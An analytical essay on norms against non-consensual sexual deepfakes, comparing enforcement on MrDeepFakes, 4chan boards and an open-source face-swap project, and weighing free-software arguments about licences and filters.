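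Communities that disagree about most other rules all reject sexual images of children. The face-swap project publicly opposes child pornography, MrDeepFakes banned deepfakes of anyone under age, and Civitai has published a commitment to remove models built to produce child sexual abuse material. The arguments above hardly apply here, because children cannot consent and because many countries punish mere possession of such images, where private use is therefore no defence.

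The rule still requires moderators to judge age, which is not always simple. MrDeepFakes had a list, empty in August 2024, for people who had only recently turned 18. Members should not target anyone on it, since many of the available pictures might show them as minors.

There is little evidence on how well the norm holds, and it is not reassuring. Han and colleagues found one buyer on MrDeepFakes who seemed to be asking for a sexual image involving two boys. Nobody replied in public, although sellers on the forum answered almost 95 per cent of paid requests, so members may have disapproved. But no moderator removed the request or warned the buyer, and someone may have answered in private. As part of its audit, AI Forensics set up its own Spaces on Hugging Face and found that 6.7 per cent of the requests it monitored targeted a minor.

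The two findings concern different kinds of behaviour. The buyer on MrDeepFakes posted his request where other members could read and react to it. A visitor to a Space types into a box, so the AI Forensics figure describes what some people ask for when they think no other user is watching, not what Hugging Face's regular contributors would tolerate. Cui and colleagues sorted the targets on the 4chan board into celebrities and others, not by age, so their figures can't show how often users there broke the norm.

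### Lines outside sexual content

In their public statement, the face-swap project's leaders also condemn changing faces "with the intent of hiding its use", whatever the video shows. On fake news, one participant said a video is wrong if it would fool your grandmother into believing something bad about somebody. Another, who runs a marketing firm that uses deepfakes, follows the standards of journalists' associations. On MrDeepFakes, where most members accepted or at least tolerated sexual deepfakes, Timmerman and colleagues found nobody defending fraud.

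So the norms for political fakes rely partly on disclosure, where the norms for pornography rely on consent. The project's leaders welcome political commentary, but their statement also condemns changing faces without consent. Taken literally, these positions conflict, because a politician is unlikely to consent to ridicule. The leaders presumably think that public figures have to put up with satire that isn't presented as real, which is close to the argument from fame. That argument is more plausible for satire than for pornography, because citizens have a legitimate interest in mocking the people who govern them and no comparable interest in seeing them naked.

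## A celebrities-only rule: MrDeepFakes and a forum without one

MrDeepFakes defined a celebrity by number of followers, so an outsider can check whether members kept to its celebrities-only rule. Han and colleagues checked in late 2023, more than five years after users of the banned r/deepfakes had moved there and about eighteen months before the site closed. Cui and colleagues later studied 4chan's Adult Requests board, which has no rule about targets. Comparing the two studies is a poor way to test whether such a rule protects people who aren't famous, although each study is informative about its own forum.

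### What was on the site

In October and November 2023, Han and colleagues opened an account on MrDeepFakes and scraped the text of its public pages, but no images or videos. The site had a video collection and a forum where members discussed methods and placed orders. They counted 42,986 videos, which 1,880 people had uploaded and visitors had watched more than 1.5 billion times. More than 90 per cent of the videos named the person shown, 3,803 people in all. Each of the ten most popular targets appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while over 40 per cent of those named appeared in only one.

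Members had also posted 830 requests offering payment and 411 asking for a free video. The researchers randomly sampled 263 of the paid requests and sorted them by motive, how the buyer described the target and what the buyer wanted from a seller. Most bargaining happened in private, so only 58 posts contained a usable price. Those prices ranged from $1 to $1,500.

### The rules and how members broke them

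The celebrities-only rule required the people depicted to have, among other things, "significant influence" on social media, which on most platforms meant more than 100,000 followers. Buyers had to name the celebrity they wanted. A member who broke the rule against "negative" depictions, such as rape scenes, would be warned if the original film was professional pornography and banned if it was not.

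To check the celebrity rule, Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, who together accounted for over 95 per cent of the videos. Of these, 271 people, or 14 per cent, fell far below the thresholds. The researchers found no online presence for 29 of them and no profile with enough followers for the other 242.

Some of the 271 were still public figures, including 38 Guatemalan newscasters with few or no followers, who appeared in more than 300 videos from two uploaders. A newscaster may be famous in her own country without being popular on Instagram. That argument doesn't apply to the 29 people with no online presence, although some may have deleted their accounts because of the deepfakes. The researchers did not look up the other 1,861 people on the list, who appeared in few videos each and were probably less famous on average.

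The figure for "negative" content is rougher. The researchers searched titles, descriptions and tags for words connected with violence, rape, abuse and humiliation, and found 1,017 videos, 2.37 per cent of the total. They would have missed any video whose uploader left such words out. They also included a term for group sex, which need not involve assault. Some of the videos showed the celebrity committing the abuse.

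Buyers broke the rules too. Nearly 11 per cent of the sampled requests did not name the target, and in eight requests the buyer said that the target was not a celebrity. Other buyers wanted to humiliate a woman or see her hurt. Sellers offered to make these videos, and no moderator reprimanded the buyers.

Han and colleagues describe all this as "little enforcement of posted rules". MrDeepFakes moderators could see breaches, unlike the face-swap project's leaders, who can't see most misuse. Names were on the video pages, anyone could search for "abuse", and moderators sometimes replied in the request threads. Even so, members had little reason to expect a sanction.

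### Why moderators did so little

One possible reason is that nobody checked the videos before they appeared. The site's administrators said they did check uploads, which took several days, but they exempted the 488 "verified creators", about a quarter of all uploaders. To qualify, a maker had to show technical knowledge and have an account at least 30 days old, three videos still on the site and no warnings from moderators. Verification therefore established that people made their own videos, but not whether they chose permitted targets.

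This exemption could account for many of the breaches, but Han and colleagues do not report how many came from verified creators. It can't account for the requests, which stayed public. There is also little sign that moderators removed videos later. The researchers could no longer open 1,948 of the videos, and three-quarters of the deleted ones carried a notice that the creator had requested the deletion. That leaves fewer than 500 that moderators might have removed, although any video they rejected at upload would have left no trace.

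Money explains the sellers' behaviour fairly well. They typically answered paid requests within 16 hours but took five days to answer unpaid ones, and more than a quarter of the unpaid requests got no answer. When two buyers asked for videos of people they knew, verified creators offered to make them. The visible sums were modest, however. If all 830 paid requests had led to a sale at the average price of $87.50, sellers would have earned about $73,000 over roughly the site's first five years. Private sales must have added an unknown amount to this.

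Income is a less obvious reason to upload a free video of an obscure person, but it may have played a part. About a quarter of video descriptions gave contact details or invited viewers to get in touch privately. The two people who uploaded the newscasters described themselves as specialists in Latin American targets, and a large collection would have helped them advertise it.

Of the 55 verified creators who answered paid requests, two were moderators and members of staff, so some of the people responsible for enforcing the rules were also selling videos. One moderator who advertised services complained that a rival had done such poor work for a client that he deserved a ban. Another member said the site did not want to cheat its own members. These remarks suggest that people in charge cared about rules that protected buyers. The women in the videos weren't customers, and a moderator who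 strictly enforced the celebrity rule would have turned away business, possibly including their own.

Some members also saw commissions as a way to contribute to the community. In about 7 per cent of the sampled requests (about 19), the buyer said that other members would benefit, usually because the site had no video of that person yet. Ten requests treated deepfakes as art. Han and colleagues regard the wish to contribute as a motive that earlier research on online abuse had missed. This motive conflicts with a celebrities-only rule because the most famous women already had hundreds of videos, so anyone looking for gaps had to choose someone less famous. One buyer recommended a woman who they said hardly existed outside Instagram and Twitch. But far more requests, nearly a quarter of the sample, mentioned the buyer's own sexual pleasure. The wish to contribute may have led some members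 to request lesser-known women, but it can't explain why moderators allowed the resulting videos.

Finally, the owners gained from growth. Paid requests more than tripled after 2021, and by July 2024 MrDeepFakes was among the world's 10,000 most popular websites. It sold its own digital tokens, which members spent on downloads and other services. The researchers could not estimate the income from tokens without buying some and so paying the site. The owners also depended on just 657 uploaders, who had supplied more than 95 per cent of the videos, and banning even a few of them might have deprived the site of a lot of material.

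Growth did not depend on breaking the celebrity rule, though. The 20 people shown most often were well-known actresses and American or Korean musicians, and 86 per cent of the targets the researchers checked were not far below the thresholds. Removing the rest would probably have lost the site few views. The owners may have seen no reason to enforce the rule, especially as they advertised the site as a "safe-haven without censorship". Of the four explanations, the moderators' conflict of interest has the most direct support, but that support consists of two people and a few remarks.

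### A board without a rule

Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 threads from the Adult Requests board over 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. The threads contained 49,874 image and video files. The researchers used software to pick out the sexual images, and then to pick out which of those AI had generated or altered. They counted every video they could process, because more than 98 per cent of a sample of 200 were AI-made sexual videos. This left 15,902 images and 8,203 videos, or 24,105 items in total.

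Non-celebrities appeared in 60.3 per cent of videos and 53.5 per cent of images, or 55.8 per cent of the material overall. They were the subject of 74.8 per cent of requests. Most of the material showed ordinary people because so many users asked for them, not because providers favoured them. The researchers matched 21.7 per cent of requests for non-celebrities with a finished item, compared with 25.2 per cent of requests for celebrities.

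The researchers counted 61 providers who used a name and posted at least five items each. These 61 made 4,981 items, or 20.7 per cent of the total. The ten most productive made about two-thirds of the 4,981, and the busiest made 780. It is unknown how many people made the other 79 per cent, because about 91 per cent of posts on the board are anonymous and one person can post many times. MrDeepFakes also relied on a small group of producers, so this concentration was not unique to a board without a celebrities-only rule.

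These providers affected what other users asked for. They had started all five of the threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the busiest provider opened a new thread. Six of the ten most productive providers had opened threads with conditions. Some accepted only people the requester knew, while others wanted only Asian women or only young women. Such conditions are much easier to enforce than the MrDeepFakes rule was, because a provider can ignore a request they dislike. No moderator has to act, and nobody has to agree on what counts as a celebrity. But the conditions reflect the provider's tastes and don't protect the person in the picture.

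The board's users also share attitudes, although they have no rule about targets. *High risk, small platforms* (Oehmig, 2026) analysed 7,616 posts from across 4chan, collected from December 2025 to early March 2026 by searching for words such as "deepfake". Users called the makers "wizards" or "wiz" 777 times and offered them praise in return for images. A smaller number argued that women who post photographs of themselves have agreed to what others do with them, which extends the argument from fame to anyone with a social media account. Oehmig also found that abusive posts face little risk of removal. Because users can expect approval and no penalty for making NCII, the community's expectations encourage the abuse, whereas those of another community might restrain it.

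### How far to trust the 55.8 per cent

Cui and colleagues used Gemini, Google's AI model, rather than human reviewers to sort the 24,105 items into celebrities and others. Gemini first tried to identify the person from the face alone, then used the whole picture to confirm or correct its answer. This method was right on 88 of 100 test images, compared with 68 for an older classifier.

A 12 per cent error rate matters when the result is close to half. If the method was equally likely to mislabel a celebrity and an ordinary person, the true share of non-celebrities would be about 58 per cent, close to the published figure. The share would be about 44 per cent if every error was a celebrity whom Gemini failed to recognise, and about 68 per cent if every error was an ordinary person labelled as a celebrity. These estimates assume that the 100 test images resemble the whole collection.

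Gemini seems more likely to have missed celebrities than to have mistaken ordinary people for them. It was instructed to name someone only when it was very confident, yet the researchers counted influencers with little more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, and few people or programs would know their faces. It is therefore probable, but not certain, that most items showed ordinary people. It is safer to say that most requests targeted non-celebrities, because an error of 12 points would still leave their share above 60 per cent.

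The share of celebrities may be slightly lower in an ordinary month. The Winter Olympics took place during the 41 days, and Graphika's *Abusing Athletes* reports that 4chan users made and traded sexual images of female Olympic athletes.

### Comparing the two forums

| | MrDeepFakes | 4chan's Adult Requests board |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on targets | Celebrities only | None, though some providers set conditions |
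| Period | Videos online in late 2023, some of them years old | 41 days in early 2026 |
| What researchers counted | People | Images and videos |
| Followers needed to count as a celebrity | More than 100,000, or 200,000 on TikTok | More than 10,000, for influencers |
| Who decided | Researchers, one person at a time | Software, 88 per cent accurate |
| Result | 14 per cent far below the thresholds | 55.8 per cent not celebrities |
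| Pictures that makers needed | Usually thousands | As few as one |

The difference between 14 and 55.8 per cent cannot simply be credited to the rule, because the two percentages measure different things. A site's share of non-celebrities can depend heavily on whether researchers count people or videos. If none of the 1,861 people whom Han and colleagues did not look up were celebrities, non-celebrities would make up 56 per cent of the people on MrDeepFakes, almost exactly the figure for 4chan, but those 1,861 people would still account for less than 5 per cent of the site's videos.

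Using the same definition of a celebrity for both sites would probably widen the gap. Some of the 271 people on MrDeepFakes would count as celebrities if 10,000 followers were enough, and some of the influencers on 4chan would no longer count if they needed 100,000. Counting people instead of items on 4chan would also raise the share of non-celebrities, since each non-celebrity tends to appear in only a few items.

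The 4.7 per cent that Cui and colleagues give for earlier research is not a good baseline either. They do not say which study it comes from, and it may be the share of targets who were not women, since Han and colleagues found that 95.3 per cent of the people they looked up were women. Han and colleagues' own figure for people far below the celebrity thresholds was three times as high as 4.7 per cent.

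Requests allow a closer comparison because they show what users of both forums wanted. On MrDeepFakes, at most 11 per cent of the sampled buyers hid the target's name or said that the target was not a celebrity. On the Adult Requests board, about 75 per cent of requests were for non-celebrities. Some of the people named on MrDeepFakes may have been little known, but probably not enough to close the gap. So users of the two forums asked for different kinds of people, at least in public.

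The rule may have contributed to this. Some buyers may have left out a name because they knew the site did not allow the target, and others may have gone elsewhere or asked a seller privately. About 15 per cent of the sampled requests invited sellers to reply in private, where nobody could count what followed.

The tools also changed between the two studies, which alone might explain much of the gap. Most makers on MrDeepFakes used face-swap programs, and moderators advised them to gather thousands of pictures of the target. Members freely shared such collections for celebrities, but only 8 per cent of the 326 threads asking for a new collection received a link to one. So for most of the time the celebrities-only policy existed, a member would usually have struggled to make a video of a colleague even without the rule. Programs that needed only a few pictures had begun to appear on the forum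 by 2023, but members complained that they handled difficult scenes badly. By 2026, a user of the Adult Requests board could give a provider a single photograph.

The users also differed. People came to MrDeepFakes to watch videos as well as order them, so makers who wanted an audience had good reason to choose a famous face. On the Adult Requests board, one person's request is enough to start a thread, and most requesters pay nothing. A requester who wants a picture of a classmate doesn't need anyone else to recognise her.

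Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, followed a long-running thread on 4chan's general board, /b/, from June to November 2025. They labelled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and 190 as requests for private people. Many users made images with LoRAs, and the thread's guides linked to 156 LoRA files of 141 women, all celebrities. Neither the thread nor 4chan's Adult Requests board limited whom users could target, yet celebrities made up 97 per cent of labelled requests in the thread and 25 per cent on the Adult Requests board.

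Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers counted. Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text, so a photograph posted with the words "her, please" would not register as a request for a private person. They found 17,702 requests for images, most of which were labelled as neither celebrity nor private-person requests. Cui and colleagues looked at the photographs and classed people as non-celebrities when the software did not recognise them. The first method therefore tends to undercount private people, while the second tends to count minor celebrities as non-celebrities. The two places also overlap, because the thread moved to the Adult Requests board in November 2025, two months before Cui and colleagues began collecting data.

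A better test of a celebrities-only rule would compare forums in the same months, when their users had the same tools. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* covers a large, unnamed forum that might suit. Its deepfake section allows only deepfakes of adults who meet one of several criteria for being well known, and more than 12,000 people have contributed to it. The researchers counted its posts through September 2025 but did not check whether the people shown met the criteria. Someone could look those people up one by one, as Han and colleagues did for MrDeepFakes, and do the same for a sample from 4chan. The comparison would then cover the same period, tools and definition of a celebrity, though the two sites' users would still differ.

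## Refusing help to misusers: an open-source face-swap project

The leaders of the face-swap project that Widder and colleagues studied can't stop anyone from running their program, but they refuse to give technical advice to people who want to make sexual deepfakes. Providers on 4chan's Adult Requests board can similarly ignore requests they dislike. Refusing advice only hinders people who need it. Most beginners did in 2022, when face-swap software was hard to use, but fewer do now.

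### The interviews

Widder and colleagues wanted to know how members of an open-source AI project reason about the ethics of their work. They chose deepfake software as an extreme case, where ethical disagreements would be easy to see. Widder asked the project's leaders for permission to recruit its members. The leaders wrote the recruitment message with him, and one of them posted it in the project's chat server.

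Most of the eleven interviewees came from the United States or Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44, somewhat older than usual in open source. The median participant had programmed for seven years and spent two years with the project. Some had written or tested the code, others answered users' questions or moderated the channels, and some used the program as a hobby or for paid work. Widder interviewed most of them by video call, for 30 to 93 minutes, and two by text chat. He also watched conversations in the chat server and work on GitHub, where he found people generally polite and cooperative.

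The researchers warn that what people say in interviews may explain little about how they behave. Recruitment also limited the sample, because a leader posted the invitation in a server that bans anyone who discusses sexual content. Users who had already been banned never saw it, and a member who was secretly making sexual videos had little reason to volunteer. So the interviews are good evidence of the leaders' rules and reasons, but they show very little about what refused users did next.

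This evidence is also old. Widder and colleagues presented the paper in June 2022 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, two months before Stable Diffusion was publicly released. One user of the face-swap program told them he had never seen a deepfake that could fool people, and he expected the cost of video memory to prevent convincing ones for some time.

### How the project refuses

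The project's leaders say in a public statement on GitHub that they will not support non-consensual, illegal or otherwise unethical uses. One participant called this a "very public policy". People who read the statement know that help is conditional before they ask for it.

The ban on sexual content covers both the message board and the chat server, so beginners have to seek advice in places that forbid the subject.

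Some people still ask for help with misuse. The leaders discuss bans privately before imposing them, which presumably helps them treat similar cases alike. Ordinary members also apply some pressure. One participant said most people in the community are rather hostile to newcomers who want tips on pornographic deepfakes. In Bicchieri's terms, newcomers learn what others expect of them, as well as what the moderators will punish.

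A banned user can no longer ask questions, learn from the experience of several hundred other people or show them finished videos. The user keeps the program, though, and can still read the instructions on GitHub. Widder wrote in his article for Stack Overflow that the developers know this. One leader described refusing support as the best they can do.

Widder and colleagues write that these efforts are having "clear effects". Their evidence is that users of the program thought the developers were doing about all they could. This shows that some members believed the leaders were sincere, which matters for a norm, but not that anyone made fewer sexual deepfakes. The researchers did not count refusals or bans, or follow the people the leaders turned away.

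### Why volunteers can refuse help

The project's leaders released the program under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run it for any purpose. Free-software developers call this principle Freedom 0, and the participants treated it as settled. A rule against pornographic use would contradict the terms on which the leaders had given the program away. A refusal to help does not:

1. The licence gives everyone the right to run, study, change and share the code.
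2. It gives nobody a right to a developer's time.
3. Answering a question is new work, and volunteers choose what they work on.

A leader can therefore refuse to help someone without taking back anything the licence granted. One participant reasoned this way, saying he didn't need to teach anybody to put an actress's face into pornography. Widder and colleagues borrow the phrase "punt to culture" from Christopher Kelty, an anthropologist of free software, for this sort of move, in which developers who can't or won't control users through law or code try to persuade them instead.

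Refusing help is also less likely to split the project than adding a technical restriction. Users who dislike a restriction in the code have a reason to start a fork without it, but those who are only refused advice don't, because the original program already does what they want.

The argument from labour is awkward for leaders who refuse to advise misusers, though, because they still spend their free time improving the program that misusers run. In *Episode 4*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, Widder says that many open-source projects are short of workers, so volunteers could slow the technology down by putting their effort elsewhere. The participants mostly thought that rival projects would carry on regardless.

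The leader who overlooked pornographic use in the crash logs used those logs to make repairs. Each repair helped the people whose programs had crashed, including people he would have banned if they had described the same fault in the chat server. This was inconsistent if he aimed to deny misusers any help, but it makes more sense if he mainly wanted to keep sexual deepfakes out of the project's public spaces.

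### Conviction, reputation and pressure from platforms

Participants had their own moral convictions, and besides consent, some relied on a more everyday test. One said he didn't know how to define right and wrong, but suggested asking whether he would show the video to his mother.

They also had reputations to protect. People who make deepfakes for films or advertising lose work and respect if the public sees the technique as a form of pornography. One professional complained that sensational coverage made it hard to explore ethical uses, and another participant said that many of them now prefer the term "synthetic media". The same professional called a competing project that promotes NCII "unprofessional". One leader said he wasn't naive, so he wouldn't feel particularly bad if someone used the software for something he disagreed with, but it would bother him if the result went viral with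 the project's name attached.

Platforms put more concrete pressure on the project. After press reports linked it with NCII, it faced the Google delisting, the GitHub login, and bans on some members by Discord, which hosts the chat server. One leader worked with GitHub to remove pornography from old bug discussions from before he took over. He also adopted a code of conduct, because GitHub required one before it would lift the login. Another leader said he wanted people to find the software without facing a flood of NCII. A user approved of the public statement because GitHub might otherwise have shut the project down.

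These accounts support different explanations for different rules. GitHub's condition explains the code of conduct. Widder and colleagues do not report any platform telling the leaders to ban people who ask for help, so conviction or worry about reputation more likely explains the bans. The handling of the crash logs, which outsiders can't see, looks more like worry about reputation than conviction, but the evidence is one man's account, and he also said he discouraged such uses where he could.

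### A rival that offered the help

The leaders felt that platforms had treated them unfairly. Another deepfake project linked from its GitHub page to a pornographic site and used that site's forum for technical support, yet it had apparently faced no similar restrictions.

Widder and colleagues do not name the rival, but their description fits DeepFaceLab, which Vice investigated in 2022 in *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’*. DeepFaceLab's page sent users to MrDeepFakes for its main guide, collections of face pictures and discussion of the software. Vice's reporters also saw chats in which one of the developers solved technical problems for people clearly making NCII. He told the reporters that developers are not responsible for how people use their tools, and that MrDeepFakes had the most complete guide, which people had put together over years.

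Members of DeepFaceLab's chat server did not post explicit pictures there, because Discord forbids sexual deepfakes, but they answered questions about sexual videos and sent one another to the guide on MrDeepFakes. In September 2021 one user suggested that putting the main guide next to a huge collection of deepfake pornography seemed like encouragement. Another replied that he would now make even more deepfake pornography. The other project's server also kept explicit images out, but its members turned misusers away.

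Some requests on the DeepFaceLab server would have been hard to refuse under any rule. A member who had posted more than 400 sexual deepfakes on MrDeepFakes asked whether a certain processor had trouble running the software. Nothing in the question showed what he meant to do with the answer, so a moderator would probably have helped him unless they knew his record on the other site, in which case they could have banned him.

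Users who were refused help could also switch to the rival. They had to learn a different program, but people on its forum would help them. Neither Vice nor Widder and colleagues followed anyone who switched, so it is unclear how common this was.

Widder and colleagues add that it isn't clear the first project had broken GitHub's rules. They advise platforms to publish rules that consider how people use a tool, and to enforce them consistently. Uneven enforcement gives developers little reason to cooperate, since the leaders who responded to the criticism did extra work while their rival kept its links.

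GitHub acted against DeepFaceLab's links two years later. In April 2024, GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* proposed a new rule and invited comments for 30 days. In the public discussion that followed, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, GitHub staff explained that the rule would forbid tools made specifically for NCII or disinformation, and tools that encourage either, but not general-purpose programs such as Stable Diffusion.

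DeepFaceLab's main developer, who goes by iperov, complained that GitHub was going to remove his project within three days. Staff replied that projects should no longer link to sites that promote and distribute NCII. He then reported that GitHub's support team had told him to remove the links to MrDeepFakes, and objected that the links led only to its forum. He said he would offer his next improvement only to "VIP customers". *DeepFaceLab*, the page he archived on 13 November 2024, no longer links to the forum.

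The complaint that the rival went unpunished was fair when the leaders made it but is now out of date. GitHub's demand concerned only the links on a page, though, so a developer could meet it and still help misusers on Telegram. MrDeepFakes shut down soon afterward, in May 2025, and its forums went offline along with its videos, according to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*. DeepFaceLab's users lost the site that had hosted the main guide, though some presumably had copies.

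### Is help still scarce?

How much a refusal hinders a misuser depends on how much help they need and how easily they can get it elsewhere. In 2022 misusers needed considerable help. One participant in the Widder study said that people who want to make pornography care only about the end result, not how the program works, but they had to set up the whole software environment and then do a lot by hand. A minor contributor guessed that the leaders kept the program difficult on purpose, to weed out people with bad intentions.

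At least one leader said he worked on the project to make a difficult area of computer science as accessible as possible. That goal conflicts with using refusal of help as a sanction. Each clearer guide or simpler menu means that honest beginners and misusers alike need less help, so refusing it has a little less effect.

The supply of help has also grown. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 posts from the long-running NCII thread on 4chan's /b/ board in 2025. About 12 per cent of the posts mentioned a resource that makers use or share, such as a LoRA, a model, a program to run it or a written guide. Three-quarters of the requests for these resources were for tools that let users make images themselves. Regulars also put step-by-step instructions on text-sharing sites, where newcomers can read them without speaking to anyone.

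People who give technical advice, whom the researchers call "educators", wrote only 1.3 per cent of the posts, but posts that shared files or guides drew more replies on average than any other kind. On this thread, people gain attention by giving the help that the face-swap project refuses.

Users there had a strong reason to learn. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 requests for images, or 0.4 per cent, received one in reply. The true share is probably higher, because software labelled the posts, and the part that judged each post's purpose scored only 0.68 out of 1 in a test. On the Adult Requests board, Cui and colleagues matched more than a fifth of requests with a finished item. Still, many people who asked for an image on the thread seem to have received nothing, and could learn to make one or pay for an app.

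Some evidence suggests that personal teaching still matters. Of the 391 people who posted under a name, 172 shared generated images. Of these, 71 had started in another role, usually just chatting, and 40 of the 71 had exchanged posts with an educator before sharing their first image. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that educators help turn newcomers into makers, and suggest that lawmakers consider rules against asking for or distributing the means of making NCII. They note that the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers people who post the images and platforms that host them, but not those who teach others to make them.

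The conclusion is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. Medeiros and colleagues do not report how many of the 219 named users who never shared an image had also talked to educators. Someone who had already decided to make images would naturally seek advice, too. The other 101 named makers had apparently not started in another role, so they must have learned elsewhere or anonymously. More than 95 per cent of all posts were anonymous, and the researchers could not follow the users who wrote them.

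Even if educators matter, the face-swap project's refusal now removes only one of many possible teachers. A law like the one Medeiros and colleagues suggest would aim at the others, but the same instructions for training a LoRA work for a painter's style and for a classmate's face. The project's moderators mostly avoid this problem because they can ask what a person is making, whereas someone who writes a public guide never meets most of its readers.

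Other people don't need to be taught, because commercial apps will undress people in photographs for them. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments mentioning these apps in six subreddits about sexual AI content, and two-thirds included a referral link. People who post these links can earn credits when newcomers sign up, so they have a financial interest in recruiting beginners. Only one of the 3,683 posts and comments used the word "consent".

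| Tool | What a beginner needs from others | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap program in 2022 | Advice on set-up and training, and often a collection of pictures | Maintainers and forum regulars |
| Released image model with a LoRA | The model, a LoRA or instructions for making one, and a guide | Model-sharing hubs, file hosts and guide writers, each for their own copies |
| Commercial undressing app | Paid or promotional credits | The app's company and the firms that handle its payments |

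The power to refuse help to misusers has moved from volunteers to companies, which can use it with some success. In October 2025 the operator of the app that promoters mentioned most changed its terms so that it could cancel their rewards. Mentions then fell sharply, though some promoters switched to other apps.

The project's refusal to help probably most hinders people who want to make long, convincing face-swap videos, since that work still takes practice. It does almost nothing to hinder someone who wants a single fake picture of a colleague. General-purpose chatbots weaken its effect further, because they can explain an error message to a user who never mentions what the video will show. These claims are inferred from how the tools work, as nobody has measured what refused users do.

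### What such projects do now

FaceSwap, an open-source program with a public statement much like the one in the study, is still under development. Gitpedia's *deepfakes/faceswap* lists version 3.0.0, released on 21 December 2025 with an installer that adds missing programs and sets up the environment. Users who run it avoid the manual set-up that one participant in the Widder study saw as an obstacle.

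Copies of FaceSwap's statement differ on sexual content. In one copy the developers rule out "creating porn", and in another "creating inappropriate content". The first wording is easier to apply, because readers can disagree about what is inappropriate. Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, part of a book about the software, rewrites the statement as principles for deepfakes in general, so the book's readers can learn the norm without joining a chat server.

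According to FaceSwap's blog, its volunteers opened an official website and forum in 2019 to help people find and use the program. FaceSwap's sponsorship page now offers donors access to supporter-only areas and says that their money helps pay for new features, bug fixes and support. This complicates the argument from labour a little, because sponsors, unlike strangers asking for free help, may feel that they have paid for an answer. Maintainers who want to keep refusing misusers would do well to say in advance that donors who misuse the program won't get help either.

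Better installers may also keep users from encountering the community's norms, which could matter more than losing the refusal of help as a sanction. Members of the project in the Widder study worried that people who never relied on the community for support might not think through what their videos do to the victims. Someone who installs a program with a few clicks and follows a written guide has no need to visit the chat server, and so may never see the notice in its welcome section or meet anyone who objects.

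## Should makers restrict use? The free-software principle, licences and filters

Makers can restrict use through a project's licence or its code, both of which reach even users who never visit its chat server. The licence can forbid some uses, and the code can block some pictures or mark every video as fake. The leaders of the face-swap project that Widder and colleagues studied discussed a pornography filter and a watermark but decided against technical restrictions.

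Members gave two kinds of reason for opposing filters, and often mixed them. Some saw "no point" in a filter because users could remove it. Others said that forcing one on people would invade their computers. These reasons lead to different views of a filter that nobody could remove. It would satisfy a developer who objects only to futile filters, but a developer who thinks users should decide would consider it worse than an ordinary one.

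Coraline Ada Ehmke leads the Ethical Source movement, which wants developers to have a say in what people do with their code. In *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, Ehmke lists the justifications that Widder's participants gave, some of which hold up better than others, and asks whether they are true or "comforting fictions".

### Users' freedom

Richard Stallman started the Free Software Foundation after he couldn't repair a printer because he couldn't edit its proprietary code. His movement has always worried most about makers who control users. GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose, before the freedoms to study it, share it and share changed versions.

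Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, an essay from 2012, defends Freedom 0 roughly as follows:

1. People disagree about which uses of software are wrong.
2. If licences could forbid uses, developers would forbid whatever they personally disliked.
3. An operating system contains hundreds of programs, so users would have to check a great many licences before starting a task.
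4. Most users would give up and switch to proprietary software.
5. Even if restrictions worked, developers should not have this power over other people, just as a pen maker should not decide what people write.

Stallman claims that restriction is wrong in itself only in the last step of his argument. In the other steps, he predicts what would happen if many developers tried it. His examples include a licence that forbids causing pain to animals, which he would oppose because he supports medical experiments on them, and a vegetable-processing program whose author hates spinach.

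The person in a sexual deepfake is not a user of the program, so none of the four freedoms protects her. The free-software developer Matthew Garrett (mjg59, 2019) raised a similar problem when he asked whether "any purpose" is the right standard if people can use software to take the same freedoms away from others, but he had no solution.

Stallman argues that the law should deal with harmful uses. A free licence doesn't protect anyone from prosecution, and a licence term against fraud would be unnecessary where fraud is already a crime. So he objects to developers making the rules, but he doesn't object to a legislature punishing people for making NCII. His argument has become stronger as more legislatures pass laws on deepfakes.

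His first premise is also less convincing for NCII than for spinach or animal experiments, because people disagree about it much less, although some members of MrDeepFakes defended sexual deepfakes. A developer could avoid the spinach problem by forbidding only acts that are already crimes, but the licence term would then add little to the law. A term would matter most where the law has a gap, and there the developer would be imposing a personal judgement.

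Ethical Source supporters reply that developers deserve freedom too, including the freedom to decide what their unpaid work is for. The GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?* argues that the freedom to choose any licence is really a form of power, because it distinguishes decisions that mainly affect the person making them from those that mainly affect others. By that test, making a sexual deepfake of a neighbour is also an exercise of power, because it affects her far more than the person making it. Stallman could accept this and still say that a court, rather than a licence, should stop it.

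Freedom 0 rules out less than the face-swap developers seemed to think. According to the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, a programmer who keeps a program private mistreats nobody, so the principle doesn't oblige anyone to release a dangerous tool. Stallman adds that developers may leave out features that lend themselves to uses they dislike. He doesn't discuss filters, and his conclusion that a program must not restrict what its users do seems to count against them. But if the licence lets users remove a filter, they keep every legal freedom they had, and the filter looks more like a choice of features. A developer can probably ship one without violating the principle.

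One leader of the face-swap project regretted that he couldn't control how people used the program, though he had helped choose the licence that gave up this control. That choice is hard to reverse because the GNU General Public License requires anyone who publishes a changed version to do so on the same terms, and a new licence would need the consent of many anonymous contributors.

### A neutral tool

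One contributor told Widder and colleagues that "you can't really blame the project", because nobody blames the makers of paint and canvas for an offensive picture. Others compared the program to Photoshop. The argument is that a tool has good and bad uses, and the user, who chooses between them, bears all the blame.

The last step of this argument is weak, because a user's guilt doesn't remove the maker's responsibility for what the tool makes easy. Widder and colleagues cite the philosopher Bruno Latour, who argued that an object's design invites some uses and makes others harder. One of their participants similarly thought that a restriction in the code would stop many people who wanted to make pornography.

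Defenders can answer that making a tool harder to misuse also makes it worse for everyone else. One participant said it would be bad to hold back a wonderful technology because of "a couple of bad actors", and compared deepfakes to psychedelic drugs, which governments banned for decades and doctors now use against depression. This argument depends on how common misuse is. The 2019 count, in which nearly all deepfakes online were NCII, suggests far more than a couple of bad actors. However, it covers only published videos, so it may miss harmless clips that people made for their friends.

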